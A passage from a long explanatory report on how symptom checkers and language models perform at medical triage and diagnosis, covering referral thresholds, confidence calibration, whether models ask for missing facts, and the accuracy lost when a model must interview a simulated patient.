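Rearranging this gives the threshold:

p > C_u / (C_u + C_m)

Suppose that missing a bleed is 200 times as bad as an unneeded visit. (All the costs here are illustrative.) The threshold is then 1/201, or about 0.5%. Counting each unneeded visit as one unit, the options for the 1,000 people with headaches compare like this:

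| Policy | Unneeded visits | Missed bleeds | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer everyone | 990 | 0 | 990 |
| Send everyone home | 0 | 10 | 2,000 |
| Ask whether the pain peaked within a minute and refer those who say "yes" | about 50 | 1 | about 250 |

At the starting risk of 1%, a system that asks nothing should refer all 1,000 people. A "yes" raises the risk to 15%, which is above the referral threshold, and a "no" lowers it to 0.1%, which is below, so a system that asks should refer only the people who answer "yes". Asking saves about 740 units compared with referring everyone, or roughly three quarters of an unneeded visit per person.

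Ranking questions by how much they reduce expected loss gives a different order from ranking them by information gain. In the version with migraine and tension headache, asking whether the pain throbs gained more information than asking about onset. Here it doesn't reduce expected loss at all, because either answer leaves every patient above the referral threshold.

Nobody can say exactly how many unneeded visits a missed bleed is worth, so it helps to see how the result moves:

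| Cost of a missed bleed, in unneeded visits | Referral threshold | Refer everyone | Send everyone home | Ask and act on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.7% | 990 | 50 | about 55 |
| 50 | 2.0% | 990 | 500 | about 100 |
| 200 | 0.5% | 990 | 2,000 | about 250 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 990 | 10,000 | about 1,050 |

Asking is the best policy if one missed bleed is considered as bad as about 6 to 940 unneeded visits. If a missed bleed is considered worse than that, a single "no" isn't reassuring enough to keep anyone at home, and if it is considered less bad, even a "yes" doesn't justify a visit.

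The quality of the question matters more. If only half of bleeds cause a headache that peaks within a minute, as in the study that Rainer and colleagues cite, asking misses five bleeds and totals about 1,050 units. That is slightly more than referring everyone, because the risk after a "no" is 0.53%, just above the threshold. The system would have to ask something else, perhaps about fainting or a stiff neck, before it could advise anyone to stay at home.

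The result also depends on how many people abandon the conversation. If everyone who does so stays at home, asking about onset would still be better than referring everyone immediately, unless more than about 42% of people left at that point. A second question would help less. In the original example, one bleed remains among the 941 people who answer "no", so even a perfect follow-up could save only 200 units, or about a fifth of a visit per person.

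The formula also assumes that a hospital visit catches every bleed and that the 990th unneeded visit does no more harm than the first. The second assumption would be false in a crowded emergency department.

### Why the probabilities have to be calibrated

The threshold works only if the probabilities are calibrated, which means that about 1% of people given a risk estimate of 1% have the condition. Suppose a program estimates a 0.3% risk for each of 1,000 people when the true risk is 1%. That error of 0.7 percentage points would lead it to send everyone home, for a loss of 2,000 units, about twice the 990 units lost by referring them all.

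A common calibration test would barely detect this error. It groups answers into ten bands of stated confidence, each ten percentage points wide, and compares the average confidence in each band with the share of correct answers. Risks of 0.3% and 1% fall into the same band. Such tests also tend to measure confidence in the model's top answer, whereas a referral may depend on a condition it ranked third.

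The confidence a model states in its answer often doesn't match its accuracy. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five models 500 questions from Indian medical entrance examinations and asked for a confidence score with each answer. GPT-5 answered 83% correctly, with an average confidence of 81%. But GPT-4o answered 78% correctly with an average confidence of 91%, and Mistral 7B, a small open model, answered 50% correctly with an average confidence of 99%. Warning the models that information might be missing lowered their average confidence by at most about four percentage points.

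The researchers then replaced the correct option with "insufficient information". GPT-5 chose it only 19% of the time and GPT-4o 38%, although GPT-5's average confidence fell to 69%. The test is a little unfair because the questions still contained all their facts, so a model could work out the right answer and not find it among the options. The test therefore measures reluctance to leave a question unanswered more than the ability to notice a missing fact.

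*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a consultation by revealing 583 cases in stages, starting with a single exchange or sentence. It compared 27 ways of estimating confidence. Some of these use the probabilities a model assigns to the pieces of words it writes, which can mislead when medical terms are long. In one example, the first piece of "anticholinergic toxicity" was uncertain, but once the model had written it, the rest was almost certain to follow, which raised the average probability of this wrong diagnosis to 0.75.

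Simply asking GPT-4.1 to state its confidence as a number worked better in one respect, because its average confidence rose almost in step with its accuracy as facts accumulated. This number was much less useful for judging a particular diagnosis. A correct diagnosis had higher confidence than an incorrect one only about 63 to 68% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

Ren and colleagues' method, MedConf, looks up the symptoms expected with the leading diagnosis and marks each as supported, missing or contradicted. For a patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, it gave appendicitis only 30% confidence because decisive symptoms were missing. Across models and datasets, it ranked the correct diagnosis above the incorrect one 67 to 80% of the time.

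Ren and colleagues ended conversations with simulated patients once the model's confidence reached a threshold. The results depended heavily on how they measured confidence, though none of the methods described here was right more than 36% of the time. With word probabilities, conversations ended after an average of 5.2 utterances and 24% of diagnoses were correct. With the model's stated confidence, they ran to 25 utterances and 36% were correct, but much of that gain could come from the extra questions. Two other methods are fairer to compare because both stopped after about 18 utterances. MedConf was correct 36% of the time, and a method that checks whether the model gives the same answer repeatedly was correct 30% of the time.

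*Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) reports that user feedback, such as attempts at persuasion, can worsen a model's calibration (how well its confidence matches its accuracy) during a conversation. A confidence threshold for when to answer may therefore work on written cases but fail with a patient who insists that they only have a migraine.

### Can a model tell that facts are missing?

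Li, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *MediQ*, built an early test of this ability from medical exam questions and 140 skin cases. A language model playing the doctor received a multiple-choice question and the patient's age, sex and main complaint. Another program had the patient's full record and answered the doctor model's questions with the relevant facts from it. At each turn, the doctor model could ask a question or choose an answer.

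Without an explicit option to ask, the models always answered straight away. When told they could ask, they still asked nothing in most cases, and their accuracy fell by an average of 11.3% in relative terms. Two models' scores on the exam questions show the pattern:

| Information and instructions | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 36.7% | 46.3% |
| Opening information, no questions | 45.6% | 58.5% |
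| Opening information, with the option to ask | 42.2% | 55.1% |
| Opening information, best abstention method | 50.2% | 60.9% |
| Full record | 55.8% | 84.7% |

Some of the harm came from questions that were repetitive or had no answer in the record. The models also made poor use of the answers they got. When the researchers removed the repeated questions from GPT-3.5's conversations and rewrote the rest as a paragraph, its accuracy rose by 5.7 points, to above its score when it asked no questions.

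Li and colleagues then added a separate step before each turn, in which the model judged whether it was confident enough to answer. If it wasn't, it held back its answer and asked another question. In the best version, the model wrote down its reasons and rated its confidence on a five-point scale. It did this three times, and the program averaged the ratings. Writing down reasons seems to have improved the model's questions more than its decisions about when to stop.

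The paper reports a 22.3% relative gain over simply giving the model the option to ask, although the GPT-3.5 scores in the table give 19%. The method recovered a little under half of the accuracy GPT-3.5 lost by not having the full record, but only about a tenth for Llama 3 70B, which had far more to gain.

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, found that even highly accurate models often failed to abstain on multiple-choice questions when uncertain. Giving models an explicit option to abstain helped, but larger models and more advanced prompts made little difference.

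In *Ask Before You Diagnose*, Presacan, Grama and colleagues (2026) used 1,048 real notes from a Romanian psychiatric hospital. They split each note into up to five sections and revealed another whenever the model asked for more information. This isolates the decision to stop, because the model didn't have to choose a good question. Two psychiatrists had marked the earliest section in each note that justified a diagnosis.

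After seeing only the first section of a case note, with a neutral prompt, GPT-5.4 asked for more information in only about a quarter of the cases that needed it, compared with over half for Claude Opus 4.6 and fewer than a tenth for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In another test, the models saw the whole note and could decline to diagnose. Most models diagnosed over 60% of the cases in which psychiatrists found the evidence insufficient. Mistral 3.1 diagnosed fewer of these cases, but it also declined to diagnose nearly 60% of the cases that had enough evidence.

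When models received the sections one at a time, telling them to be careful had a similar drawback. It prevented many early diagnoses but caused many missed ones. The figures for insufficient cases are uncertain because these made up only about 9% of the notes, and the two psychiatrists disagreed on whether roughly one note in ten was sufficient.

Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, added the option of passing the case to a clinician. They gave GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen 3.8 the same 50 synthetic patients, each described four times, with 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the facts. For 137 of the 200 descriptions, the models didn't all choose the same action. With all the facts available, Gemini gave a diagnosis 92% of the time, while Qwen asked for more information half the time, although there was none left. The models ran with different settings (GPT's reasoning was switched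 off), so the study can't show which has the best judgement.

Yang and Wu also compared how Qwen responded to one fact it had chosen and to one picked at random. It went on to diagnose 68% of the time with the chosen fact and 57% with the random one, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The diagnoses it made with the chosen fact were no more accurate (65% against 67%). An extra fact can apparently make a model more likely to answer without making its answers more reliable, which is a problem for any system that lets the model decide when to stop asking.

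Making a model ask more questions doesn't necessarily help. In Kesmen and colleagues' interviews with simulated patients who had several conditions, GPT-5.6 typically stopped after seven questions. When the researchers made it ask 20, it mostly added wrong diagnoses. For patients with four conditions, its list after 20 questions contained an average of only 1.9 correct diagnoses.

A model can also collect plenty of evidence for the wrong answer. *DIPSY* (2026), a test of psychiatric interviews, describes an interview in which Qwen3 235B wrongly diagnosed major depression but got full marks for the evidence supporting it. The model had kept asking questions that confirmed depression and hadn't accounted for findings that contradicted it. A stopping rule that only checks support for the leading diagnosis would have let the model stop.

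Training may work better than instructions. Liu, Qu and colleagues looked for conversations in which one question and answer sharply raised the chance of a correct diagnosis, and labelled that point "stop". They swapped that exchange for a less useful one, so that the chance of success fell below 30%, and labelled the result "continue". The two conversations are the same length and differ only in the last exchange, so a model can't learn to stop because a conversation is long. After training on such pairs with written explanations, the model stopped at better points and reached more correct diagnoses than models trained by other methods, though the tests used only simulated patients.

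## How accurate are symptom checkers that do not use language models?

Researchers have tested symptom checkers for longer than diagnostic chatbots, mostly with vignettes, which are short written patient cases with the relevant facts already selected. A tester enters the main symptom, answers the checker's questions from the text and compares the result with a reference answer. The checker's questions still have to elicit the facts, but the tester's answers are much clearer than those a person in pain would give.

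*Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage* (Semigran, Linder and colleagues, 2015) tested 23 free symptom checkers on 45 vignettes, an approach that many later studies copied. Fifteen vignettes described patients who needed emergency care (for a blood clot in the lung, for example), 15 described patients who needed ordinary medical care (for an ear infection) and 15 described patients who needed only self-care (for a cold). The checkers listed the correct diagnosis first in 34% of evaluations and in the top 20 in 58%. According to Chambers and colleagues, doctors given nearly the same vignettes put the correct diagnosis first 72% of the time, so the text usually contained enough information to reach it.

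The triage advice was right in 57% of evaluations overall: 80% for emergencies, 55% for ordinary care and 33% for self-care. Most of the mistakes were recommendations for more urgent care than the patient needed. A checker can score well on emergencies through caution alone. One of the 23, iTriage, sent everybody to hospital, which was the right advice for every emergency but only a third of the vignettes overall.

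### Listing the right condition

Later reviews found similar diagnostic accuracy. *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools* (Wallace, Chan and colleagues, 2022) covered ten studies. Across them, the average share of cases with the correct diagnosis listed first ranged from 19% to 37.9%. The lowest figure comes from 34 patients with inflammatory arthritis who entered their own symptoms. Results for a single checker varied even more. WebMD's checker listed the correct diagnosis first in 3% of emergency records of patients with hepatitis C and in 53% of a set of general vignettes.

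*Triage and Diagnostic Accuracy of Online Symptom Checkers* (Riboli-Sasco, El-Osta and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 14 studies, five of which were also in the 2022 review. In studies that reported an average across several checkers, the correct diagnosis came first in 26 to 38% of cases. Individual checkers ranged from 3% to 72%, and the highest result was from Ada, which calculates probabilities. General practitioners scored about the same as that highest result, 71 to 72%, in the two studies that included them, though on different cases.

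In 2020, Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues repeated the 2015 test on 22 checkers, 14 of which offered diagnoses, using the same 45 vignettes (*Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, 2022). The median checker put the right diagnosis first in 45.5% of cases, up from 35.5% in 2015, and six of the seven checkers tested both times had improved. But the vignettes had been public for five years, and developers may have trained their software on them. Another team tested 36 checkers in 2020 on a partly new set of vignettes and got a median of 34.3%.

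*Longitudinal Changes in Diagnostic Accuracy of a Differential Diagnosis List* (Harada et al., 2024) studied 381 patients who had used Ubie's symptom checker in a Japanese hospital's waiting room. The checker asked each patient about 20 questions, and staff helped those who struggled. Its list of ten suggestions included the final diagnosis for 45% of patients. The figure was 44% in each of the first two years and 48% in the third, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

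Accuracy varied widely between patients. The list contained the right diagnosis for 54% of patients with typical symptoms but only 14.5% of those with atypical ones. It did so for 55% of patients with common diseases and 24% of those with uncommon ones. All the patients went into hospital within 30 days, and their average age was 68, so they were sicker and older than most people who look up a symptom at home.

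Some of the errors may come from the information the checker collected. In an earlier study by the same group, doctors who read the histories this checker took reached the right diagnosis only 56% of the time. Harada and colleagues also cite research in which symptom checkers collected only 30% of the relevant findings and were poor at identifying which symptoms a patient did not have.

### Advising how urgently to seek care

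Wallace and colleagues give a range of 48.8 to 90.1% for correct triage, which makes checkers look better at triage than at diagnosis, but the figures at both ends are doubtful. Without the two studies that produced them, the averages run from 49 to 67%. The study behind the 48.8% assumed that nearly everyone who had come to an emergency department needed emergency care, an assumption that Riboli-Sasco and colleagues criticise. The 90.1% comes from a study of eight checkers and 200 vignettes, for which a later review gives an average accuracy of 25.9%. The study scored accuracy and safety separately, so the 90.1% is probably the share of advice that counted as safe, which can include overly cautious advice.

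In their 2023 review, Riboli-Sasco and colleagues judged triage accuracy suboptimal in nine of the 13 studies that measured it. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* (Ilicki, Edman and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of 27 to 92% for average triage accuracy, apparently taken from that review.

The five-year follow-up found no overall improvement in triage, but it did find a change in the kind of mistake:

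| Measure | 2015 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct triage, median checker | 59.1% | 55.8% |
| Emergencies recognised, median checker | 85.7% | 51.9% |
| Other cases recognised as not emergencies, median checker | 82.1% | 93.3% |
| Over-triage errors for each under-triage error | 2.8 | 1.1 |

The last row includes only checkers that could recommend self-care. They sent 18% of self-care cases to emergency care in 2015 and only 3% in 2020. That drop spares people unneeded visits, but it came with more missed emergencies. The overall result is worse if a missed bleed is anywhere near 200 times as bad as an unneeded visit.

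Part of the change came from testing different products. Only eight of the 15 triage checkers from 2015 were still available, and five of those eight had improved overall. Schmieding and colleagues also scored three checkers more strictly. These three give separate advice for each condition they suggest. The 2020 test counted the advice for the first condition, whereas the 2015 test counted the most urgent advice. Stricter scoring of three checkers can't explain the whole drop, and in the other 2020 study the median checker also recognized only 61.5% of emergencies.

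Even when a checker in the 2020 test listed the right condition first, its triage advice was wrong 38% of the time, and only about half of those errors were over-triage. Some developers may have assigned a condition the wrong urgency, or an urgency that suits another country's health system.

### Are checkers better than people's own judgement?

The usefulness of a checker that is right 56% of the time depends partly on how often its users would be right alone. *Benchmarking Triage Capability of Symptom Checkers Against That of Medical Laypersons* tested 91 American adults without medical training on the 45 vignettes. They chose the right level of care 60.9% of the time, compared with 58% for 15 checkers from the 2015 test, and most participants did better than all but five of the checkers. In the 2020 test, a few checkers did better than the typical layperson at deciding whether a case was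 an emergency, and a few others at deciding whether it needed medical care at all, but none did better at both.

*Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviews 19 studies of triage by symptom checkers, laypeople and language models. Triage accuracy ranged from 11.5 to 90.0% for individual checkers, 47.3 to 62.4% for laypeople and 57.8 to 76.0% for language models. The language models were from the GPT-3 and GPT-4 generations, which developers have since replaced.

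| Care needed | Symptom checkers | Laypeople | Older language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 74.5% | 67.9% | 66.7% |
| Non-emergency | 69.7% | 70.8% | 94.1% |
| Self-care | 42.1% | 35.6% | 10.8% |

These are averages across different studies, so small differences mean little. The low self-care scores are more informative, because all three groups often sent people to a doctor for problems they could have treated at home. Kopka and colleagues conclude that laypeople most need help deciding when self-care is enough, and that only some checkers can help.

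An average over checkers that range from 11.5 to 90% is of little use to someone choosing one. If one checker is right 90% of the time and another 10%, their average is 50%, which describes neither. The average also depends on which cases the researchers chose. The 2015 success rates of 80% for emergencies, 55% for ordinary care and 33% for self-care would produce quite different totals in different groups of patients (the mixes here are illustrative):

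| Emergencies | Ordinary care | Self-care | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 56% |
| 10% | 30% | 60% | 44% |
| 70% | 25% | 5% | 71% |

The checker looks far better in the last row than in the second only because the test contains more of the cases it handles well.

Measured accuracy also depends on how a study scores the advice. Symptomate, another checker, scored 11.5% in one study and 77.8% in another. The low score comes from the study with 200 vignettes, which divided urgency into six levels, so advice to see a doctor within the wrong number of days could count as an error. Most studies used three or four levels, and two studies used only two. The 90% score was for Doctorlink, which only one study in the review had tested.

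### A test on cases that telephone triage got wrong

The Swedish study by Ilicki and colleagues has some of the best results in this literature, but those results depend heavily on how the test was designed. Swedish healthcare providers must report events that seriously harmed a patient or could have done so. The researchers collected 146 reports about healthcare advice, turned 69 into vignettes and had seven doctors enter each vignette into a rule-based checker. The checker chose the right level of urgency in 91% of the trials, and the right level or a higher one in 94%.

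The result is encouraging because human triage had failed in all of these cases. Software has an advantage here because it doesn't leave out questions by mistake. Ilicki and colleagues cite a study of malpractice claims about Swedish telephone triage, in which the main errors were not following the decision support and not listening to the caller.

But the right answer in this test was whatever the national telephone protocol recommends, and the checker's rules are based on that protocol, so the test largely measures how faithfully the software reproduces it. Immediate care was also the right answer in three quarters of the trials analysed. A program that always recommended it would have scored 75% for accuracy and 100% for safety, where the checker scored 94%. Some of the researchers work for Platform24, the company that makes the checker.

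The study excluded the cases most relevant to incomplete descriptions. The team left out 77 of the 146 reports before testing, mainly because they lacked enough information, and also dropped extremely atypical cases. It later removed five more vignettes as too vague. One described a 26-year-old woman with a cough, a heavy feeling in her chest and "breathing complaints". The checker asked whether she had trouble breathing at rest, while walking or during exertion, and its advice depended on the answer, which the vignette didn't give. The question is sensible, but the study can't show what happens when a real patient answers it badly.

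The doctors were also instructed to assume a sudden onset when a vignette did not state how the symptoms began. For a severe headache, that would give the checker a fact that a patient is likely to leave out.

### Who enters the symptoms, and who decides what is right?

Even doctors working from a script made mistakes in 58 of the 448 Swedish trials with usable vignettes (13%), either leaving out a symptom or entering one that wasn't in the text. One tester, for instance, reported sudden weakness in an arm that the vignette described only as painful and swollen, which raised the urgency to immediate. The researchers excluded these trials from the main result. They note that the checker's advice always suited the symptoms entered, which is a fair defence of the software, but a patient who enters the wrong symptoms can still get unsuitable advice.

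Most studies in the 2025 review had just one person enter the cases, and some used medical professionals. In the 2020 follow-up, a research assistant who had no clinical training and was not a native English speaker entered them. Schmieding and colleagues consider this their greatest limitation. They also cite a study in which laypeople given the same cases often entered them differently. A test with one careful tester leaves out this variation and may overestimate how well the checker works for the public.

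The vignettes are usually too neat. The original 45 came from textbooks and other medical sources, and *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes* notes that clinicians may describe symptoms differently from patients. Neat vignettes may hide poor performance on less typical cases, since accuracy in the Japanese results fell from 54% to 14.5% when the symptoms were atypical. Of the 19 studies in the 2025 review, 17 had a high or unclear risk of bias in at least one respect, most often in how they chose their cases.

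Reference answers are also open to dispute, particularly for triage. Two of the Swedish vignettes described children who were very thirsty or urinating a lot, which can be a sign of diabetes. Under the protocol, a clinician should see these children within a few hours, but the checker's designers had deliberately allowed 24 hours if the child had no other warning signs, such as vomiting, confusion or breath that smells of acetone. All 14 trials of these two vignettes therefore counted as under-triage, making up more than half of the study's 25 under-triage errors. Whether the checker was wrong depends on which time limit is medically sounder.

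A study's funding is a reason for caution, but it isn't enough to decide which results to believe. *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker* reports a study of 200 vignettes led by a team from Ada. Ada ranked first of the eight checkers, listing the right diagnosis first in 48% of cases. Ada also led in an independent test, reported by Ceney, Tolond and colleagues (2021) in *Accuracy of online symptom checkers and the potential impact on service utilisation*. A non-clinical researcher entered 50 vignettes, and Ada listed the right diagnosis first in 72% of them. The two scores aren't directly comparable because 44 of those 50 vignettes came from the public 2015 set.

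### What people do after an assessment

Accurate advice helps only if people act on it. *From Advice to Action* (Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) followed people who used Ada in the app of CUF, Portugal's largest private healthcare network. Before the assessment and again after reading its report, users stated what care they planned to seek. The researchers then checked medical records from the next 14 days and emailed people who had no recorded visit. Three senior doctors judged which level of care each patient had needed, without knowing what Ada had advised.

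Among 363 patients who did not end up in an emergency department, the share with an appropriate plan rose from 30.0% before the assessment to 35.3% straight after it. The share with an inappropriate plan stayed at 59%, so the gain matched a fall in the share who were unsure. Ada's advice was right for 77% of this group, but most of the patients who received correct advice still had no appropriate plan afterwards. Across the whole study, more than half of the participants intended to see a specialist, both before and after the assessment.

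People acted more appropriately than they had planned to. In a nearly identical group of 382, 64.4% went to the right level of care, compared with 29.8% whose original plans were right. The app had by then offered them links to suitable services, including video consultations and same-day appointments, and many people who had planned to see a specialist saw a primary care doctor instead. Cotte and colleagues can't separate the effect of the advice from that of convenient booking. The accuracy of Ada's advice did not significantly predict whether people went to the right level of care after adjustment for their plans, age and sex.

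Ada Health (2026) announced that its assessment "changed the behavior of 3 in 5 patients", based on a study in which 59.1% of the patients whose behaviour was known departed from their original plan. The study had no control group, and some patients would have changed their plans anyway as they got better or worse, or when they found out which appointments were available.

The patients were also a small and unusual group. About 16,000 people completed an assessment, but only 1,470 entered the study, and the researchers learned what 721 of them did. Participants had to share their report with a CUF doctor, which favours people who already intend to seek care. Several of the researchers work for Ada and others for CUF, although a CUF statistician independently audited the analysis.

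Of 717 patients, 13.4% had planned an emergency visit and 21.2% made one, although the paper's discussion describes a reduction. The increase isn't necessarily bad, since the reviewers considered 72% of the emergency visits appropriate, and over half of those were by people who hadn't originally planned to go. Of those who had planned an emergency visit, 37 went elsewhere or stayed at home. The doctors could assess 29 of them and thought 27 had been right not to go. The other two, one with pneumonia and one with a suspected broken wrist, had not followed Ada's advice to seek emergency care.

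Other groups of patients said that Ada would have made little difference to them. In *Patients' Utilization and Perception of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Symptom Assessment*, 86% of respondents in a British general practice waiting room said it would not have changed their decision. In *Patient's Perception of Digital Symptom Assessment Technologies in Rheumatology*, 80% said they would have done nothing differently. But people who are already waiting for a doctor have less to decide. A randomised trial that Cotte and colleagues cite provides stronger evidence of an effect. In that trial, laypeople's triage accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% when they used a checker. The trial took place outside clinical care, so it doesn't show what people do when they are ill.

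### Which checkers are still in use?

Ada remains in use, and Ada Health was promoting its work with CUF in March 2026. England still runs NHS 111 online, which was among the more accurate of the checkers tested repeatedly in the 2025 review, with scores from 52 to 80%. Most Swedish regions were using the Platform24 checker when Ilicki and colleagues published their study in September 2025. The 2015 test included WebMD, Isabel and Symptomate, which were all still available in 2020.

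Developers can change a symptom checker's questions or advice at any time, so old scores may apply to a version that is no longer available. Symptomate, for example, never recommended self-care in the 2015 test but did so in 2020. *Evaluating the diagnostic and triage performance of digital and online symptom checkers*, a study of heart attack cases, found that the developers of all eight checkers it tested stated in their terms of use that the checkers were "not designed to provide medical diagnosis, advice, or treatment".

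## How much accuracy is lost when a language model must find the facts itself?

Language models have become good at diagnosing vignettes, but a message such as "my head really hurts" leaves out most of what a vignette contains. To find out what that costs, researchers give a model the same cases twice, once complete and once as a patient it has to question. The difference in accuracy is the gathering loss:

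gathering loss = accuracy with the complete case − accuracy after the interview

A model that correctly diagnoses 80% of cases when given the complete case, but 50% when it has to question the patient, has a gathering loss of 30 percentage points.

### The same 1,000 cases, complete and by interview

*Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) introduces a large test of this kind called Hx2Dx ARENA, after the medical shorthand for history ("Hx") and diagnosis ("Dx"). It uses 1,000 case reports from the New England Journal of Medicine, all about patients who could speak for themselves. The researchers split each report into a script of what the patient could plausibly tell a doctor, a registry of every examination finding and test result, and the final diagnosis.

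The model playing the doctor starts with a one-sentence referral that gives the patient's age, sex and reason for coming. On each turn it can question the patient, request an examination or test, or give its diagnosis. After 50 turns it must give a diagnosis. Another language model plays the patient, answering briefly in everyday words and volunteering nothing. The registry returns the real results, including scans and other images, and reports a test as unavailable if the original doctors never did it.

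If one of the cases were the 50-year-old woman whose headache was "different and much more intense" than her usual migraines, the referral might mention only a headache. The model would learn about the difference only if it asked about earlier headaches, and it would see the CT scan only if it requested it. In the complete version, the model gets the referral, the whole script and the whole registry in a single message, so the same evidence is available in both versions.

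| Model | Complete case | After its own interview | Gathering loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9% | 47.4% | 36.5 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7% | 54.4% | 25.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1% | 50.3% | 24.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7% | 38.5% | 36.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | 23.6% | 34.3 |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1% | 21.9% | 34.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 25.7% | 29.4 |

All seven models lost at least 24.8 points of accuracy when they had to interview the patient. GPT-6 Luna was the best at diagnosing complete written cases but came third in interviews, so a ranking based on written cases would not have identified the best model for interviewing patients. It also lost the most points, partly because it started with the highest accuracy. It lost about 44% of its accuracy on complete cases, compared with 61% for Ministral 8B and 32% for GLM 5.3 Flash.

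Short interviews don't explain the loss of accuracy. Interviews that ended in a wrong diagnosis were usually slightly longer than those that ended in a right one. GPT-6 Luna and Gemma both used nearly all of their 50 turns, yet their accuracy differed by more than 20 points. Gemini and Llama both stopped after about 20 to 25 turns, and their accuracy also differed widely.

### Giving every model the same interview

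A model can fail an interview either by never obtaining the decisive fact or by misreading it. To separate these causes, Ravenda and colleagues took the conversations of GLM 5.3 Flash, the best interviewer, and removed its diagnoses. They then gave the conversations to each of the other models as if that model had conducted them itself, and asked for a diagnosis.

| Model | After its own interview | After GLM's interview | Share of its gathering loss recovered |
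|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 23.6% | 48.0% | 71% |
| Ministral 8B | 21.9% | 45.9% | 70% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25.7% | 44.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 38.5% | 52.2% | 38% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 47.4% | 56.3% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 50.3% | 54.1% | 15% |

Llama 4 Scout's accuracy doubled when it was given better evidence, so misreading the evidence was not its main problem. When all the models worked from GLM's conversations, the gap between the best and worst shrank from 32.5 percentage points to 11.4, so most of the original gap came from what the models had asked for. GPT-6 Luna scored slightly higher with these conversations than GLM did (56.3% against 54.4%, which could be chance). Luna's third place therefore reflects its questions more than its reasoning.

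Even with GLM's conversations, the other models stayed 9.9 to 27.6 points below their accuracy with complete cases, and the cause of this remaining loss is less clear. Ravenda and colleagues attribute it to evidence that GLM also failed to obtain, which is plausible, since GLM itself scored 25.3 points lower than it did with complete cases. But a long conversation may also be harder to use than an orderly case, and this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

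Besides good questions, the conversations gave the weaker models GLM's written interpretations of the scans and other images, so some of the improvement may come from GLM's skill at reading images. The questions can also reveal what the interviewer suspects. For example, questions about a stiff neck and fainting, followed by a request for a CT scan, are a strong hint that the interviewer was worried about a bleed.

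### Why the loss may differ for someone at home

The accuracy lost to fact-gathering in this test reflects the examinations and investigations a model requests as well as the questions it asks. GLM requested markedly more investigations than any other model, which may largely explain why its conversations were so useful. The complete cases include scans, blood tests and biopsies, some of which nearly reveal the diagnosis. A chatbot user at home has no registry of such results, so the loss of 24.8 to 36.5 points can't be attributed to poor history-taking alone.

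The differences between specialties fit this explanation. Average accuracy after the interview was 27% for lung disease, where the evidence often comes from imaging and breathing tests, but 51% for psychiatric cases, which depend more on what the patient reports. The psychiatric figure is rough because it comes from only 18 cases.

The cases are also unusually hard. Journals publish them for their teaching value, and many involve rare diseases or unusual symptoms. Infections and cancers make up 41% of them. A model that misses a rare infection in this test might still competently question a patient with an ordinary headache.

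Some of the cases date back to 1992 and may have been in the models' training data. A model would recognise a complete case more easily than a one-sentence referral, so familiarity could raise the scores for complete cases and exaggerate the loss of accuracy.

The scoring is generous, because an answer counted as a success even if it named only the right kind of disease or mechanism and not the exact diagnosis. Ravenda and colleagues argue that such an answer would still send the patient to the right specialist, a reasonable argument when the exact diagnosis is a genetic variant or a particular type of tumour. If only exact diagnoses count, accuracy after the interview falls to 36.6% for GLM, 27.6% for GPT-6 Luna and below 8% for each of the three weakest models.

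Unlike the scripted patient, many real people would mention unprompted that a headache was the worst of their life, which would reduce the loss of accuracy. But real patients also misremember things and misunderstand questions, which the scripted patient never does, and this would increase the loss.

The test doesn't include the largest reasoning models, so the strongest current systems might lose less accuracy. Better reasoning alone doesn't guarantee a smaller loss, since GPT-6 Luna was the most accurate model on complete cases but lost the most accuracy.

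### Do other tests find the same loss?

An earlier comparison used simpler cases. Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, introduced CRAFT-MD, which turns written cases into conversations with a simulated patient. They used 2,000 cases, of which 1,800 came from questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination and 200 were about skin diseases. Four models had to diagnose them in several formats, with and without four answer choices. GPT-4, the best of the four, scored as follows:

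| What GPT-4 had to work with | With four answer choices | Without choices |
|---|---|---|
| The complete written case | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| A summary of its conversation with the patient | 66.9% | 27.2% |
| The conversation itself | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| The patient's opening description only | 52.0% | 13.3% |

GPT-4's accuracy was lower when it had to gather the facts itself than when it was given the complete case, by 19.3 percentage points with answer choices and 22.2 without them. The other three models also lost accuracy in both formats. Without choices, asking questions raised GPT-4's accuracy from 13.3% with the opening description alone to 26.4%. This closed less than 40% of the gap between its accuracy with the opening description and its accuracy with the complete case.

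Each summary contains only what came up in the conversation, rewritten as one orderly paragraph. If GPT-4 lost accuracy mainly because it had to piece together scattered answers, the summaries should have recovered most of the loss. They recovered 4.2 of the 19.3 points lost with answer choices and only 0.8 of the 22.2 points lost without them, and the 0.8-point gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the loss therefore came from facts missing from the conversation.

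Multiple-choice tests understate how much accuracy a model loses when it must find the facts itself. The choices contain clues, as Li and colleagues' MediQ experiments also showed, so a model can sometimes pick the right answer without the facts that should support it. GPT-4 lost about 24% of its accuracy with choices and 46% without them. The larger figure is more relevant to a person at home, who doesn't supply four possible diagnoses.

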